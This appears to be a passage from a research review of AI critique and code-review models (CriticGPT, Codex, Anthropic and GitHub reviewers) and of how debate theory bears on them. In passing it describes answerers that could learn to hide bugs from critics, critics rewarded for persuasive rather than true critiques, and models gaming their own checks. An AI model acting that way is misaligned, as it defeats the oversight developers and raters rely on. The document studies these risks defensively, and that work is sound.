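All these results concern the quality of critiques or the number of problems people find, but RLHF also depends on raters choosing the better answer. McAleese and colleagues tested this directly on difficult programming contest problems, where tests can establish which programs are correct.

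The researchers generated ChatGPT solutions to each problem until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to say which was correct, and they could not run the code. Some also saw a critique of each solution. Contractors did worse on harder problems, which left plenty of room for a critic to help, but the critiques made no significant difference.

The result may be weak evidence about the finished CriticGPT, because the critic tested was an early version, about the size of GPT-4, and did not use the search step. McAleese and colleagues also thought the contest was uneven, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce the solutions while the critic had only one attempt to find the bug. They didn't test whether more attempts would have helped the critic.

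Saunders and colleagues had encountered a similar problem in 2022, when their model's critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries but did not measurably help them choose the better of two. A rater can learn about another bug in a program and still prefer that program, sometimes correctly. If a critic points out a problem in both programs, the rater still has to judge which problem matters more.

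Even if a critic improved people's ratings, a model trained on those ratings might not write better programs. To test that, researchers would have to train one model on ratings from people with a critic and another on ratings from people without one, then compare the models' programs. McAleese and colleagues called this the ideal evaluation but found it too expensive. They instead assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data, but noted that this could fail. People make varied mistakes, but a critic may push them all towards the same one, and a reward model can easily learn a consistent mistake. For example, if CriticGPT regularly criticized programs for opening files only for reading, and raters accepted the criticism, ChatGPT might learn to give programs more access to files than they need.

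The programs in these tests were also short, and CriticGPT could not look through a project with many files. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant bugs in place of contractors, since a model's bugs might be more like the ones ChatGPT makes naturally. They did not release their data, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiments on the same programs.

### What OpenAI has said since

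In June 2024, OpenAI planned to make critics like CriticGPT a regular part of its rating work, but its later statements leave it unclear whether it did. *How we think about safety and alignment*, an undated OpenAI page from the period of its o1 reasoning model, states that the company had shown that critiques help people notice flaws, "for example when training a next-generation model using RLHF". This could mean that critics had helped to train an actual product, or refer only to the research.

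OpenAI's contractors were still rating and critiquing ChatGPT's answers in 2026, but they were not allowed to use AI tools of their own choosing. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that contracting companies had dismissed several of them for doing so. An internal document banned even Grammarly and translation tools for those who check other contractors' work. The ban doesn't show whether OpenAI has built its own critic into the rating software.

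In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a December 2025 post about OpenAI's newer code reviewer, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They were comparing it with a tool for software developers, so the remark may not apply to its use by raters.

The same post partly answers the question of how to balance missed bugs against false alarms. OpenAI trains its code-writing models using automated checks that look for as many potential mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues consider over-sensitivity acceptable in these checks. In a code-review tool for developers, they accept more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time.

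## Automated code review in daily use, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's newer code reviewer is part of Codex, an AI agent that writes software by reading files, editing them and running commands. Trębacz and colleagues described the reviewer in December 2025. One of them, Sam Arnesen, had earlier trained models to debate. The Codex reviewer criticises changes to large software projects for the developers who maintain them, unlike CriticGPT, which criticised short programs for the people who rated ChatGPT's answers.

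Developers usually propose a change through a pull request, a page showing the lines they want to add or remove. Other developers comment on particular lines and decide whether to merge the change into the project. Codex also adds comments, often before a person has looked at the change. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) recommends using Codex alongside human reviewers, not in place of them.

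### Reviewing the whole project

The quickest way to review a change with a model is to show it only the diff, meaning the changed lines and perhaps a few lines around them. But a change can look fine by itself and still break something elsewhere. Suppose a developer edits the file function from earlier so that it returns nothing, instead of raising an error, when a path is outside /safedir. Another part of the project relied on that error to stop the request, and now the request continues. A model given only the diff cannot find this bug. It may also raise false alarms, such as a warning about a missing check that another file already performs.

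The Codex reviewer can open any file in the project's repository. In this example, it could search for every place that uses the function and find the one that relied on the error. It could then write and run a short test that requests a forbidden file. According to OpenAI, the reviewer also compares what the pull request is supposed to do with what the code does.

OpenAI had experienced engineers judge review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues report that it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms once it could read the repository and run code. CriticGPT's search settings, by contrast, could only reduce missed bugs or false alarms by increasing the other. Training a model specifically for code review improved the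 results further. The ratings are noisy because the engineers were judging unfamiliar code.

### When a comment is worth making

Even with full access, a reviewer must choose which suspicions to report. Trębacz and colleagues chose to favour precision, the share of reported problems that are real, over recall, the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. They reasoned that a comment is worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

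value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In this invented example, checking any comment takes a developer 10 minutes. A false alarm wastes another 20, because the developer makes a needless change or starts to ignore the tool. The table shows the value of a comment in minutes.

| Suspected problem | Minutes saved if it is real | 90% likely to be real | 50% likely | 20% likely |
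|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security hole | 600 | +528 | +280 | +94 |
| Ordinary bug | 60 | +42 | +10 | −14 |
| Typo in a note to other developers | 5 | −7.5 | −17.5 | −25 |

With these numbers, an ordinary bug is worth reporting if it is at least 37.5% likely to be real, and a security hole if it is at least about 5% likely. The typo is never worth reporting, because even a correct comment takes more time to check than it saves. Experienced engineers who labelled comments for *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) similarly marked as noise a warning that a change to the web framework Django might not work on versions of Python older than 2.7.

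Suppose a change contains four ordinary bugs. A thorough reviewer makes ten comments and finds all four. That saves 240 minutes, but checking the comments takes 100 minutes and the false alarms take another 120, for a net gain of 20 minutes. A selective reviewer makes four comments and finds three of the bugs. That saves 180 minutes, minus 40 for checking and 20 for the one false alarm, for a net gain of 120 minutes. The selective reviewer is much more useful unless the bug it misses is the security hole, in which case the thorough reviewer's net gain is 560 minutes and the selective reviewer's is still 120.

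The right balance therefore depends on how serious the missed bugs are, which nobody knows in advance. Trębacz and colleagues called their setting an "opinionated guess". Teams can change that setting with written instructions. A personal research notebook, for example, needs less scrutiny than a payment system.

### What OpenAI measured in use

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of comments, often with help from Codex.

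These figures show that developers find many comments useful, but they don't measure how many are correct. An author may change the code to satisfy a false complaint, especially if Codex can make the change in moments, or may agree with a comment but postpone the fix. Reactions come only from people who choose to leave them. None of these measures counts the bugs the reviewer missed. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz warned that relying on such measures could draw attention away from the worst possible failures.

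Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer cases in which merged code later needed a bug fix. This is a more relevant measure, but they gave no figures and no comparison with similar teams that worked without the reviewer.

They separately tested whether finding a bug takes less computing power than writing the code. They collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then limited how much the newer reviewer could think. Even with a small fraction of the tokens Codex used to write the code, the newer reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. More thinking mostly reduced false alarms and made its confidence more accurate.

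This supports the assumption that checking is easier than producing, at least for the kinds of bugs a model had already found. The test could not show whether the reviewer would find other kinds, or whether any new complaints were true. When the reviewer had less time to think, its recall fell faster on code Codex had written than on code people had written.

### Reviewers at Anthropic and GitHub

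Anthropic introduced a slower and more expensive reviewer in March 2026. Several agents examine a pull request at the same time, each looking for a different type of problem. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, another step checks their findings against how the code behaves and removes false alarms. The system then ranks the remaining findings by severity.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that an average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the system. The system reported problems in 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings, and in 31% of those that changed fewer than 50. In one case, it warned that a routine-looking one-line change would stop users from logging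 in to a service. The engineer later said they would not have caught the problem.

Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true error rate may be higher, because an engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. A true rate below 1% would be a large improvement on CriticGPT.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software development, has an automated reviewer called Copilot code review. GitHub started building it in 2024 and aimed for thoroughness at first, but later came to prefer fewer, more important comments. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot now does more than one in five code reviews on the site. It averages 5.1 comments per review and makes none in 29% of reviews.

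GitHub's experience supports OpenAI's findings about repository access. Letting the reviewer explore the project increased positive feedback by 8.1%. Switching to a stronger reasoning model increased it by another 6% but made reviews 16% slower, a trade-off GitHub considered worthwhile.

### How often developers act on the comments

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers outside these companies, measured the response to 54,713 AI comments on 341 public Python projects. It counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had closed the discussion beneath it.

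*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure on 300 projects, with data up to November 2025. The measure covered only comments that proposed replacement code. A proposal counted only if a developer changed the line so that it resembled the proposal more than the original, and the change survived until the merge.

| Reviewer | What counted as success | Rate | Source |
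|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Someone closed the discussion | 72.9% | Cynthia and colleagues |
| Cursor | Someone closed the discussion | 67.2% | Cynthia and colleagues |
| Codex | Someone closed the discussion | 54.8% | Cynthia and colleagues |
| AI reviewers | The proposed code reached the project | 16.6% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Human reviewers | The proposed code reached the project | 56.5% | Zhong and colleagues |

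Much of the difference between 72.9% and 16.6% probably comes from the definitions. A developer can close a discussion after fixing the problem or after deciding that the comment is wrong. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) argues that applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault are three separate outcomes. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting developers mark a closed Copilot comment as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". Cynthia and colleagues collected their data before then, so their rates combine all three kinds of closure.

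A comment can be useful even if its discussion stays open. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that had replies but remained open. In 114, developers had accepted the comment but not closed the discussion. In 112, developers had deliberately written the code that way, for a reason the reviewer had no information about. In another 67, the comment was wrong. One developer dismissed a warning by pointing out that the code four lines above already handled the problem.

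Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, or about 7%, received a reply. If engineers at Anthropic respond as rarely, the 1% of findings they marked as incorrect leaves out many that they ignored.

The lower adoption rate in Zhong and colleagues' study is more worrying for AI reviewers because the researchers applied the same measure to human reviewers. They also sampled 383 unadopted AI proposals that had received a reply. In 28.7% of them the proposed code was wrong, and in 24.0% the developers had fixed the problem another way. The critique may therefore have been useful in many cases where the suggested fix was not.

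Human reviewers also proposed code in only 20.8% of their review conversations, versus 56.6% for AI reviewers. The humans may have proposed code only in simple cases where they were confident, which would raise their adoption rate. Some human reviewers can also refuse to approve a change until the author responds, which gives authors another reason to accept their proposals.

### How many known bugs the reviewers find

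Field data can't measure recall because nobody has a list of all the bugs. To get around this, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, took bugs that people had already found and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. They then restored the project to that point and asked AI reviewers to examine the change, without telling them it contained a bug.

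On 1,000 tasks from public projects, the best reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its five highest-ranked comments. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, had identified 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the half that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of the half that came to light only afterward. Critics can therefore find many real bugs that the original reviewers missed, which the test of CriticGPT on ChatGPT's natural bugs could not show.

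Yang and colleagues calculated that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1%. This is the average of 100% for the first half, which people had caught by definition, and 64.2% for the second. It assumes that people would review just as carefully if an AI reviewer had already commented, which the researchers did not test.

Performance was up to 25.5% lower on two large private repositories than on the public projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. Across the strongest models tested, reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%.

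The models also ran the code in only about 8% of their actions. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model accepted a faulty condition because the pull request and a note in the code described what the condition was meant to do. Testing it might have exposed the mistake.

The same study provides some evidence on whether selective reviews miss bugs. The default instructions asked for important findings only. When Yang and colleagues asked for a more comprehensive list, GPT-5.6 Sol found about 5 percentage points more of the bugs within its first five comments. Opus 5 made over three more comments per review but found almost no more bugs in its first five. The researchers did not measure how many of the extra comments were false, so the results don't show which instructions would save developers more time.

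AI reviewers that find more bugs also do not necessarily improve human reviews. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who saw AI reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and did not finish faster or feel more confident. In the 2022 experiment on summaries, most of the extra flaws that people found were also minor, although those early critics were much weaker than current AI reviewers.

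### Over-reliance and shared blind spots

Trębacz and colleagues called over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. The preference for precision makes this mistake easier to make. In the invented example above, the reviewer would not report an ordinary bug to which it assigned a 30% probability, so the developer would see the same empty review as if the reviewer had found no sign of a bug.

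There are signs that people check less. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research describing reviewers as less vigilant and more likely to approve changes without a proper review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* and also found concern about over-reliance. Of those who answered a question about their role, 71% said their own reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. This may be a sensible division of work if the AI reviewer catches the low-level bugs, but it leaves fewer people looking for the ones it misses.

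The survey also found that developers who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't. The tools may still save time, since developers with the heaviest workloads may be the most likely to use them.

Another risk arises when the same model writes and reviews code, as Codex does, because a misunderstanding that leads it to write a bug may also prevent it from noticing the bug. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey in which 47% of engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

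OpenAI checks whether using the same model to write and review code weakens oversight by comparing the reviewer's comments on code from Codex and from people. Codex commented on 36% of the pull requests it had written entirely by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues considered the rates similar enough to suggest no meaningful weakening.

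But these rates don't measure the bugs that Codex writes and then cannot recognise in review. Codex makes no comment on such bugs, so the share of comments that lead to changes stays the same however many there are. A better test would have people or an unrelated model look for bugs in code that Codex had approved.

*Autonomous Code Review* (2026) tried a reviewer from a different company on 12 programming problems. In 40 completed runs, the review and revisions never changed whether the code passed hidden tests. Four programs passed both before and after the review, and the other 36 failed both times. With so few problems, this is weak evidence about whether changing the reviewer helps.

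## Which parts of debate the critique models kept

The 2022 summary critic, CriticGPT and the Codex reviewer all object to an answer in front of a judge, as Bob does on the second move of a debate. The theorem Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 covers that move, but it assumes perfect players with opposite rewards and a judge who makes no errors. None of these assumptions holds for real critics, and each failure causes a different problem.

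### Where the 2022 critic stood on the ladder

In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues compared their work with debate. They considered how high in the complexity hierarchy each of five methods for training an answerer could reach in theory. Levels 0, 1 and 2 correspond to debates with zero, one and two moves.

| Training method | What people provide | What the answerer learns to write | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
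| Imitation | Example answers | Answers like a person's | 0 |
| RLHF | Ratings of answers | Answers in which people find no flaw | 1 |
| Two-step debate | Ratings of critiques | Answers that draw no critique people accept as valid | 2 |
| Two-step recursive reward modelling | Ratings of critiques, plus ratings of answers with a critic's help | Answers in which people find no flaw even with a critic's help | 2 |
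| Iterative refinement | Edits to answers | Answers that people can't improve | 0 |

The standard problem at level 2 is to determine whether an answer exists that has no recognisable critique, so Saunders and colleagues called the help a judge needs to move up the levels "inherently critique-like". At level 3, a model would criticise critiques, and people would judge those criticisms. Refinement stays at the bottom level because people have to write the better answer themselves, and Saunders and colleagues expected it to become less useful as models become more powerful.

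Two-step debate and two-step recursive reward modelling reach the same level but use the critique differently. In two-step debate, a person judges only the critique, and the answer counts as good if the critique fails. In recursive reward modelling, the person reads the critique and then rates the answer itself.

Suppose a critic reviewing the file function correctly points out an unclear variable name and nothing else. Under the debate rule, the function fails because of this nitpick. If the critic instead says something false and misses the security hole, the function passes. With recursive reward modelling, the rater can ignore the nitpick and may still find the hole without help. Saunders and colleagues concluded that debate might be harder to get working at first because it needs a reliable model of which critiques matter, while in recursive reward modelling a person sees several critiques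 and can make up for a poor one.

Saunders and colleagues also explained why the unfavourable result of their two-step debate test might not be conclusive. Labellers may have missed flaws in the summaries through occasional carelessness, and a discriminator with enough training data averages out such errors. Debate should help more when people all miss the same flaw. The researchers suggested trying it on logic puzzles in which a critique is easy to check but the existence of a flaw is hard to predict.

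The table describes complete training methods, and neither the 2022 project nor CriticGPT completed one at level 2. The 2022 project's summary critic learned critique by imitation, so by the table's reasoning it was at level 0. CriticGPT learned from ratings of critiques, which puts it at level 1. Two-step recursive reward modelling gives the rater a critic of this kind and then trains an answerer on the assisted ratings, but McAleese and colleagues did not train an answerer this way.

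### Five conditions

This table sets the three systems against what the theorem needs.

| Condition | 2022 summary critic | CriticGPT | Codex reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic finds a flaw whenever one exists | No | No | No, and it withholds doubtful findings |
| The judge can tell a valid critique from a false one | Often, by checking the passage | Less reliably | Often, by running the code, though this can be slow |
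| The answerer trains to survive critiques | No | No | Partly, against separate automated checks |
| Answerer and critic train as opponents | No | No, though contractors tried to get bugs past the critic | No sign of it in OpenAI's account |
| The answerer can reply | No | No | A human author can, but nothing requires it |

### When the critic finds nothing

In the formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), if a perfect critic finds no objection y to the answer x, that proves x is right. A real critic can miss objections, so its failure to find one is only evidence that x is right.

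For example, suppose 400 of 1,000 programs contain a serious bug. A critic catches 72% of the bugs, about the share that the best reviewer found in Yang and colleagues' tests, and never raises a false alarm. It flags 288 programs and passes 712, of which 112 are flawed, so the proportion of bad programs falls from 40% to about 16% among those that pass. But if an answerer then trains on the critic's verdicts, it earns full reward for programs with the kinds of bugs the critic missed, so the training does not discourage those bugs.

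More thorough searching would reduce that number, but it wouldn't help with flaws that the model can detect and can't explain. The "for every y" in the formula covers only objections that the judge can check. If a summary gives a misleading impression and no sentence would let a labeller confirm it, H never returns 0 and the formula counts the summary as good. This is why the word "recognisable" matters in the description of level 2. A longer debate can make some of these objections checkable by breaking them into simpler claims, but it can't include an intuition that the model can't put into words.

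### When the judge believes a false critique

The theorem assumes that H, the human judge, never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues didn't expect that of people. They argued that above some threshold of judging ability, only the models' own abilities limit debate, and said that whether people are above it is an open question. A hallucinated bug tests this directly. If the rater can't tell that the bug is imaginary, a two-move debate ends with the wrong verdict, and no one is there to contradict the critic.

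The answerer's reply is meant for this case. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from code review, in which one model writes a large pull request and another attacks it:

1. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The answerer traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right.
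3. The critic picks one step of the trace, a call to an outside library, and says the library doesn't behave that way.
4. The answerer cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic says that the production system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

The judge now only has to look up a version number. If the exchange had ended with the critic's opening claim, the judge would have had to understand the function, the library and how they interact, or guess.

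Irving and colleagues also proposed asking the judge for an opinion after each statement to tell whether a debate has gone on long enough. If every new statement still reverses the judge's opinion at the end, the debate has not settled anything. The experiments with the summary critic and CriticGPT stopped at the critique, so they couldn't measure how many raters would have changed their minds back after a reply.

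The contractors who ranked CriticGPT's critiques during training usually knew about the bugs planted in the code, which an ordinary rater would not. The critic therefore trained with a better-informed judge than the one it was supposed to help, whereas debate tries to train good behaviour with the weak judge. This is sensible, but it helps less with hallucinated bugs, since a contractor who knows where one real bug is may still not know whether a complaint about another line is true.

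In code review, the developer who wrote the change often decides whether a review comment is right. The developer is then both answerer and judge, and knows the code well but may also want to merge it. If Codex wrote the change, the developer has to judge a dispute about code that may be unfamiliar.

### When the answerer has nothing at stake

In the theory, Alice chooses her answer knowing that Bob will attack it. For ChatGPT and the summary model, critiques could change a person's opinion of an answer but not the answers either model wrote next.

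The published detection rates come from tests on answerers that had no incentive to hide flaws from the critic. An answerer trained against the critic might learn to write flaws the critic misses, so the published rates could be too optimistic.

OpenAI trains its code-writing models against automated checks, but Trębacz and colleagues keep those checks separate from the reviewer that developers use. During training, a check can use extra information about the task instead of having to infer what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that if one verifier did both jobs, the code-writing model might learn overly cautious or stylised habits that score well with the verifier but annoy users. They also look for signs that the model has learned to game its own checks, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this. Their post doesn't describe the checks as producing written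 critiques, so the models are trained against a verifier, but not clearly against critiques.

Training an answerer on critiques would not make the setup a debate unless the critic were rewarded for beating the answerer. The argument that debate favors honesty depends on the two sides having opposite rewards, so that each gains by exposing the other's false claims.

CriticGPT was trained to maximize a reward model's predictions of human ratings, so its best strategy was to write whatever critique scored highest, true or not. No other model was rewarded for proving it wrong. Accurate raters would still make it honest, but where people judge critiques badly, there is no equilibrium argument for expecting honesty.

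CriticGPT's training kept some competition. Contractors who inserted bugs that a critic missed acted as a dishonest answerer, and critiques of the same program competed for the best ranking. Irving and colleagues had considered a similar variant of debate, in which a new pair of agents plays each step and a judge decides which of the two made the better statement. An agent in this game has no reason to defend another agent's earlier lie, but people may find it much harder to judge one statement in isolation than a whole debate.

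All three systems also kept debate's preference for evenly matched players. A much stronger player could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, and the other two systems used one model both to answer and to critique. A critic with the same ability as the answerer can plausibly recognise the errors that the answerer could recognise in its own answer. Debate also gives the two players opposite rewards, so the critic gains by pointing those errors out.

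### Debate or recursive reward modelling

The developers of these critics mostly described their work as a step towards recursive reward modelling. McAleese and colleagues called critique "only the first step" of that method, and said a single critique might be substantially weaker than longer procedures such as debate. Saunders and colleagues presented their main experiment as a trial run for two-step recursive reward modelling, since people who rate answers better with help would provide a better training signal. They asked about debate separately. For future work on recursive reward modelling, they proposed training an answerer on assisted ratings and then building critics of critics.

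Leike, the first author of the recursive reward modelling paper, was also the last author of both critic papers. In their later account of the Codex reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues name CriticGPT as an influence but don't mention debate or recursive reward modelling.

The debate paper came first, and Leike and colleagues took their comparison to complexity theory from it. But they discussed debate as an alternative to their own method, which they classed as a form of amplification that uses reward models instead of imitation. They questioned whether debate's central claim would hold beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people could judge debaters much better than themselves at persuasion and deception.

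The researchers' backgrounds don't point to a single ancestor either. Before joining OpenAI's work on critics, Trębacz was a joint first author of GopherCite, a DeepMind project in which a model supports its answers with quotations. Irving also worked on GopherCite, and in the 2022 interview with Filan he described it as groundwork for debate, because every line of argument must eventually reach a fact that the judge can check.

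In that interview, Irving defined debate as just models critiquing themselves. This definition covers every critic model, but it also covers the self-revision stage of Constitutional AI, where no judge reads the critique. It leaves out what Irving and colleagues relied on for correctness in 2018, when they wrote that getting Alice to point out flaws in Bob's arguments "requires an adversarial game". Irving was describing a broad family of methods, including debate with added evidence or attempts to provoke failures. The definition seems fair as a description of a research programme, but meeting it doesn't mean that the 2018 theorem applies to CriticGPT.

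The debate paper gave the earlier explanation of why pointing out flaws should help a weak judge. But the critics' training, in which people rate how useful a critique is, follows recursive reward modelling much more closely than it follows debate.

### Later theory and the single critique

Most debate theory since 2018 concerns long exchanges, but one result applies almost directly to a single critique. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They represented a question as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, either accepts her work or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the named gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs.

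For a circuit with s gates, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. A circuit with about a million gates needs 23 bits, 20 to identify the gate and 3 to check it. Bob objects once, and he can find the error by checking the gates one by one.

The method works because Alice shows all her working, in steps the judge can check separately. If she gave only the final output, Bob would have no step to challenge. Saunders and colleagues had noticed something similar in practice, and wrote that critiques are most interesting for answers that resemble explanations, such as a proof instead of a bare statement. CriticGPT reviewed programs that came without an argument for why each line was correct. The circuit result therefore suggests changing what the answerer must write, as well as improving the critic.

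Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier protocol from 2023, similarly requires the debaters to write out the complete argument, though it drops the assumption of unlimited computing power and still lets an efficient honest debater win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their paper on prover-estimator debate that, for a pull request, this would mean documentation so detailed that it already answers any plausible critique. Developers rarely have such documentation.

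Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, is designed to avoid that drawback. It addresses the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an argument contains a flaw too deep for either debater to locate. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true and doesn't have to say which one is false. To continue, Alice must pick a probability and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither can find the flaw, she can't reliably show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable, and he wins.

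The drawback is that Alice can lose with a correct but delicate argument. Suppose her conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being true. If each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but at 99% each it is only 37% likely. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win applies only when she has a stable argument, meaning one that doesn't depend on such small differences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Without stability, Bob can still defeat false arguments, so the protocol rejects some good work but doesn't accept bad work on average.

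These guarantees don't carry over to a single critique with no further debate. But they suggest that a critic could report that it is unsure about part of a program and ask for tests, even if it can't name a bug. The Codex reviewer instead favors precision and leaves out suspicions that aren't worth a developer's time.

All of this theory describes debaters that play well, and training may not produce them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that must learn the judge's standards from its verdicts, including in the short case of one argument and one objection. It constructs problems that opposed debaters can never learn but cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes. This is a point in favour of critics like CriticGPT, which was trained to help the rater rather than to beat an opponent. But the cooperating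 debaters in the proof both try to reach the correct answer, and developers need oversight partly because they can't assume that a model will do so.

Lechner and colleagues also studied judges that are sometimes wrong. For any constant d above 1, they found problems in which the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force mistakes in proportion to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels, k corrupted labels lead to about k mistakes plus a smaller term. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that training on critiques behaves this way. If it does, a few hallucinated bugs that raters believe could do damage far out of proportion to their number.

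## Whether replies and further critiques add to the first critique

Every extra speech in a debate costs money to generate and takes the judge time to read, so a single critique is better unless later speeches improve the verdict. Researchers can test whether they do, without further training, by varying how much of the exchange the judge sees and comparing the verdicts with known answers.

### Critiques of critiques

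If a critique is easier to check than an answer, a critique of that critique might be easier still to check. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with people and with models in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. A first-level critic compared two answers to a multiple-choice question and then gave its own answer. A second-level critic read both answers and two of these critiques before answering. A third-level critic also read two of the second-level critiques.

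In the first experiment, 32 people with bachelor's degrees played every role. They worked on 64 questions from each of five kinds of Chinese exam, with up to 20 minutes per question. The table shows how often they were right.

| Exam | Answering alone | After reading two answers | After reading two answers and two critiques | Majority vote over separate answers, with equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
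| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% |
| Maths | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% |

Accuracy rose at every level, and on four of the five exams people also worked faster at the second level than when answering alone. But someone who reads two answers and two critiques benefits from four other people's work, so the last column shows a majority vote that uses the same total effort, about five answers' worth. Second-level critics beat this vote by between 1.6 and 8.8 percentage points. They beat an equal-effort vote among first-level critics by at most 4 points, and had no advantage over it on Chinese reading. One question is worth 1.6 points, so even their largest lead over the first-level critics' vote is only two or three questions.

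A third level, tried only on English and maths, raised accuracy to 67.2% and 93.8% respectively, about three to four percentage points above the best result from voting with equal effort. The results for people therefore somewhat support the hypothesis, but most of the improvement came from having more opinions to read.

In the next experiment, two Qwen2.5 models wrote the answers and critiques, and people gave only the final judgment. The questions were hard enough that the models beat the people when both answered alone. Reading two answers from the larger model raised people's accuracy on maths from 43.8% to 68.8%. Adding the model's critiques raised it to 70.3%, and adding critiques of those critiques lowered it to 65.6%. Across two subjects and two models, the first critiques changed people's accuracy by between −3.1 and +7.8 points, and adding critiques of those critiques lowered it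 in three of the four cases.

When models played every role, their critiques mostly struggled to improve on their first answers, and more levels of critique seldom helped. When Qwen2.5-14B saw one right and one wrong answer, it reached the right answer 55.5% of the time, and when both were wrong it almost never did. At the third level, with one right and one wrong critique to read, it was right 52.3% of the time. A chain of critiques can't help a judge much if the judge is close to guessing whenever its sources disagree. These models are small and dated, so stronger ones may do better.

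The chain in these experiments is closer to a series of second opinions than to a debate, because no participant gained anything by exposing another's mistake and a critic could reject both answers.

### The first critique with and without rebuttals

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal separated the effect of the first critique from that of the replies more cleanly in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model answers a question, and another copy of it, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The two then exchange further speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In a shorter version, the judge sees only the answer and the critic's opening speech. In the consultancy condition, the answerer defends its own answer without a critic.

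The questions were 976 programming contest problems, which hidden tests could mark, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows several coloured grids before and after a transformation. The model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

The judge could see the whole problem, whereas in many earlier experiments the debaters could quote from a passage hidden from the judge. Debate helped less when the judge could read the passage too, so some of its apparent value had come from giving the judge missing information.

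Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from looking good simply by approving everything. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting right answers and one for spotting wrong ones. For wrong answers,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

where a hit is a wrong answer that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right answer that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer that it approves. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves all 100 is 80% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.89 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44. A judge that rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 4 of the 80 right ones is 86% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.75. Macro-F1 can therefore rise by much more than accuracy does.

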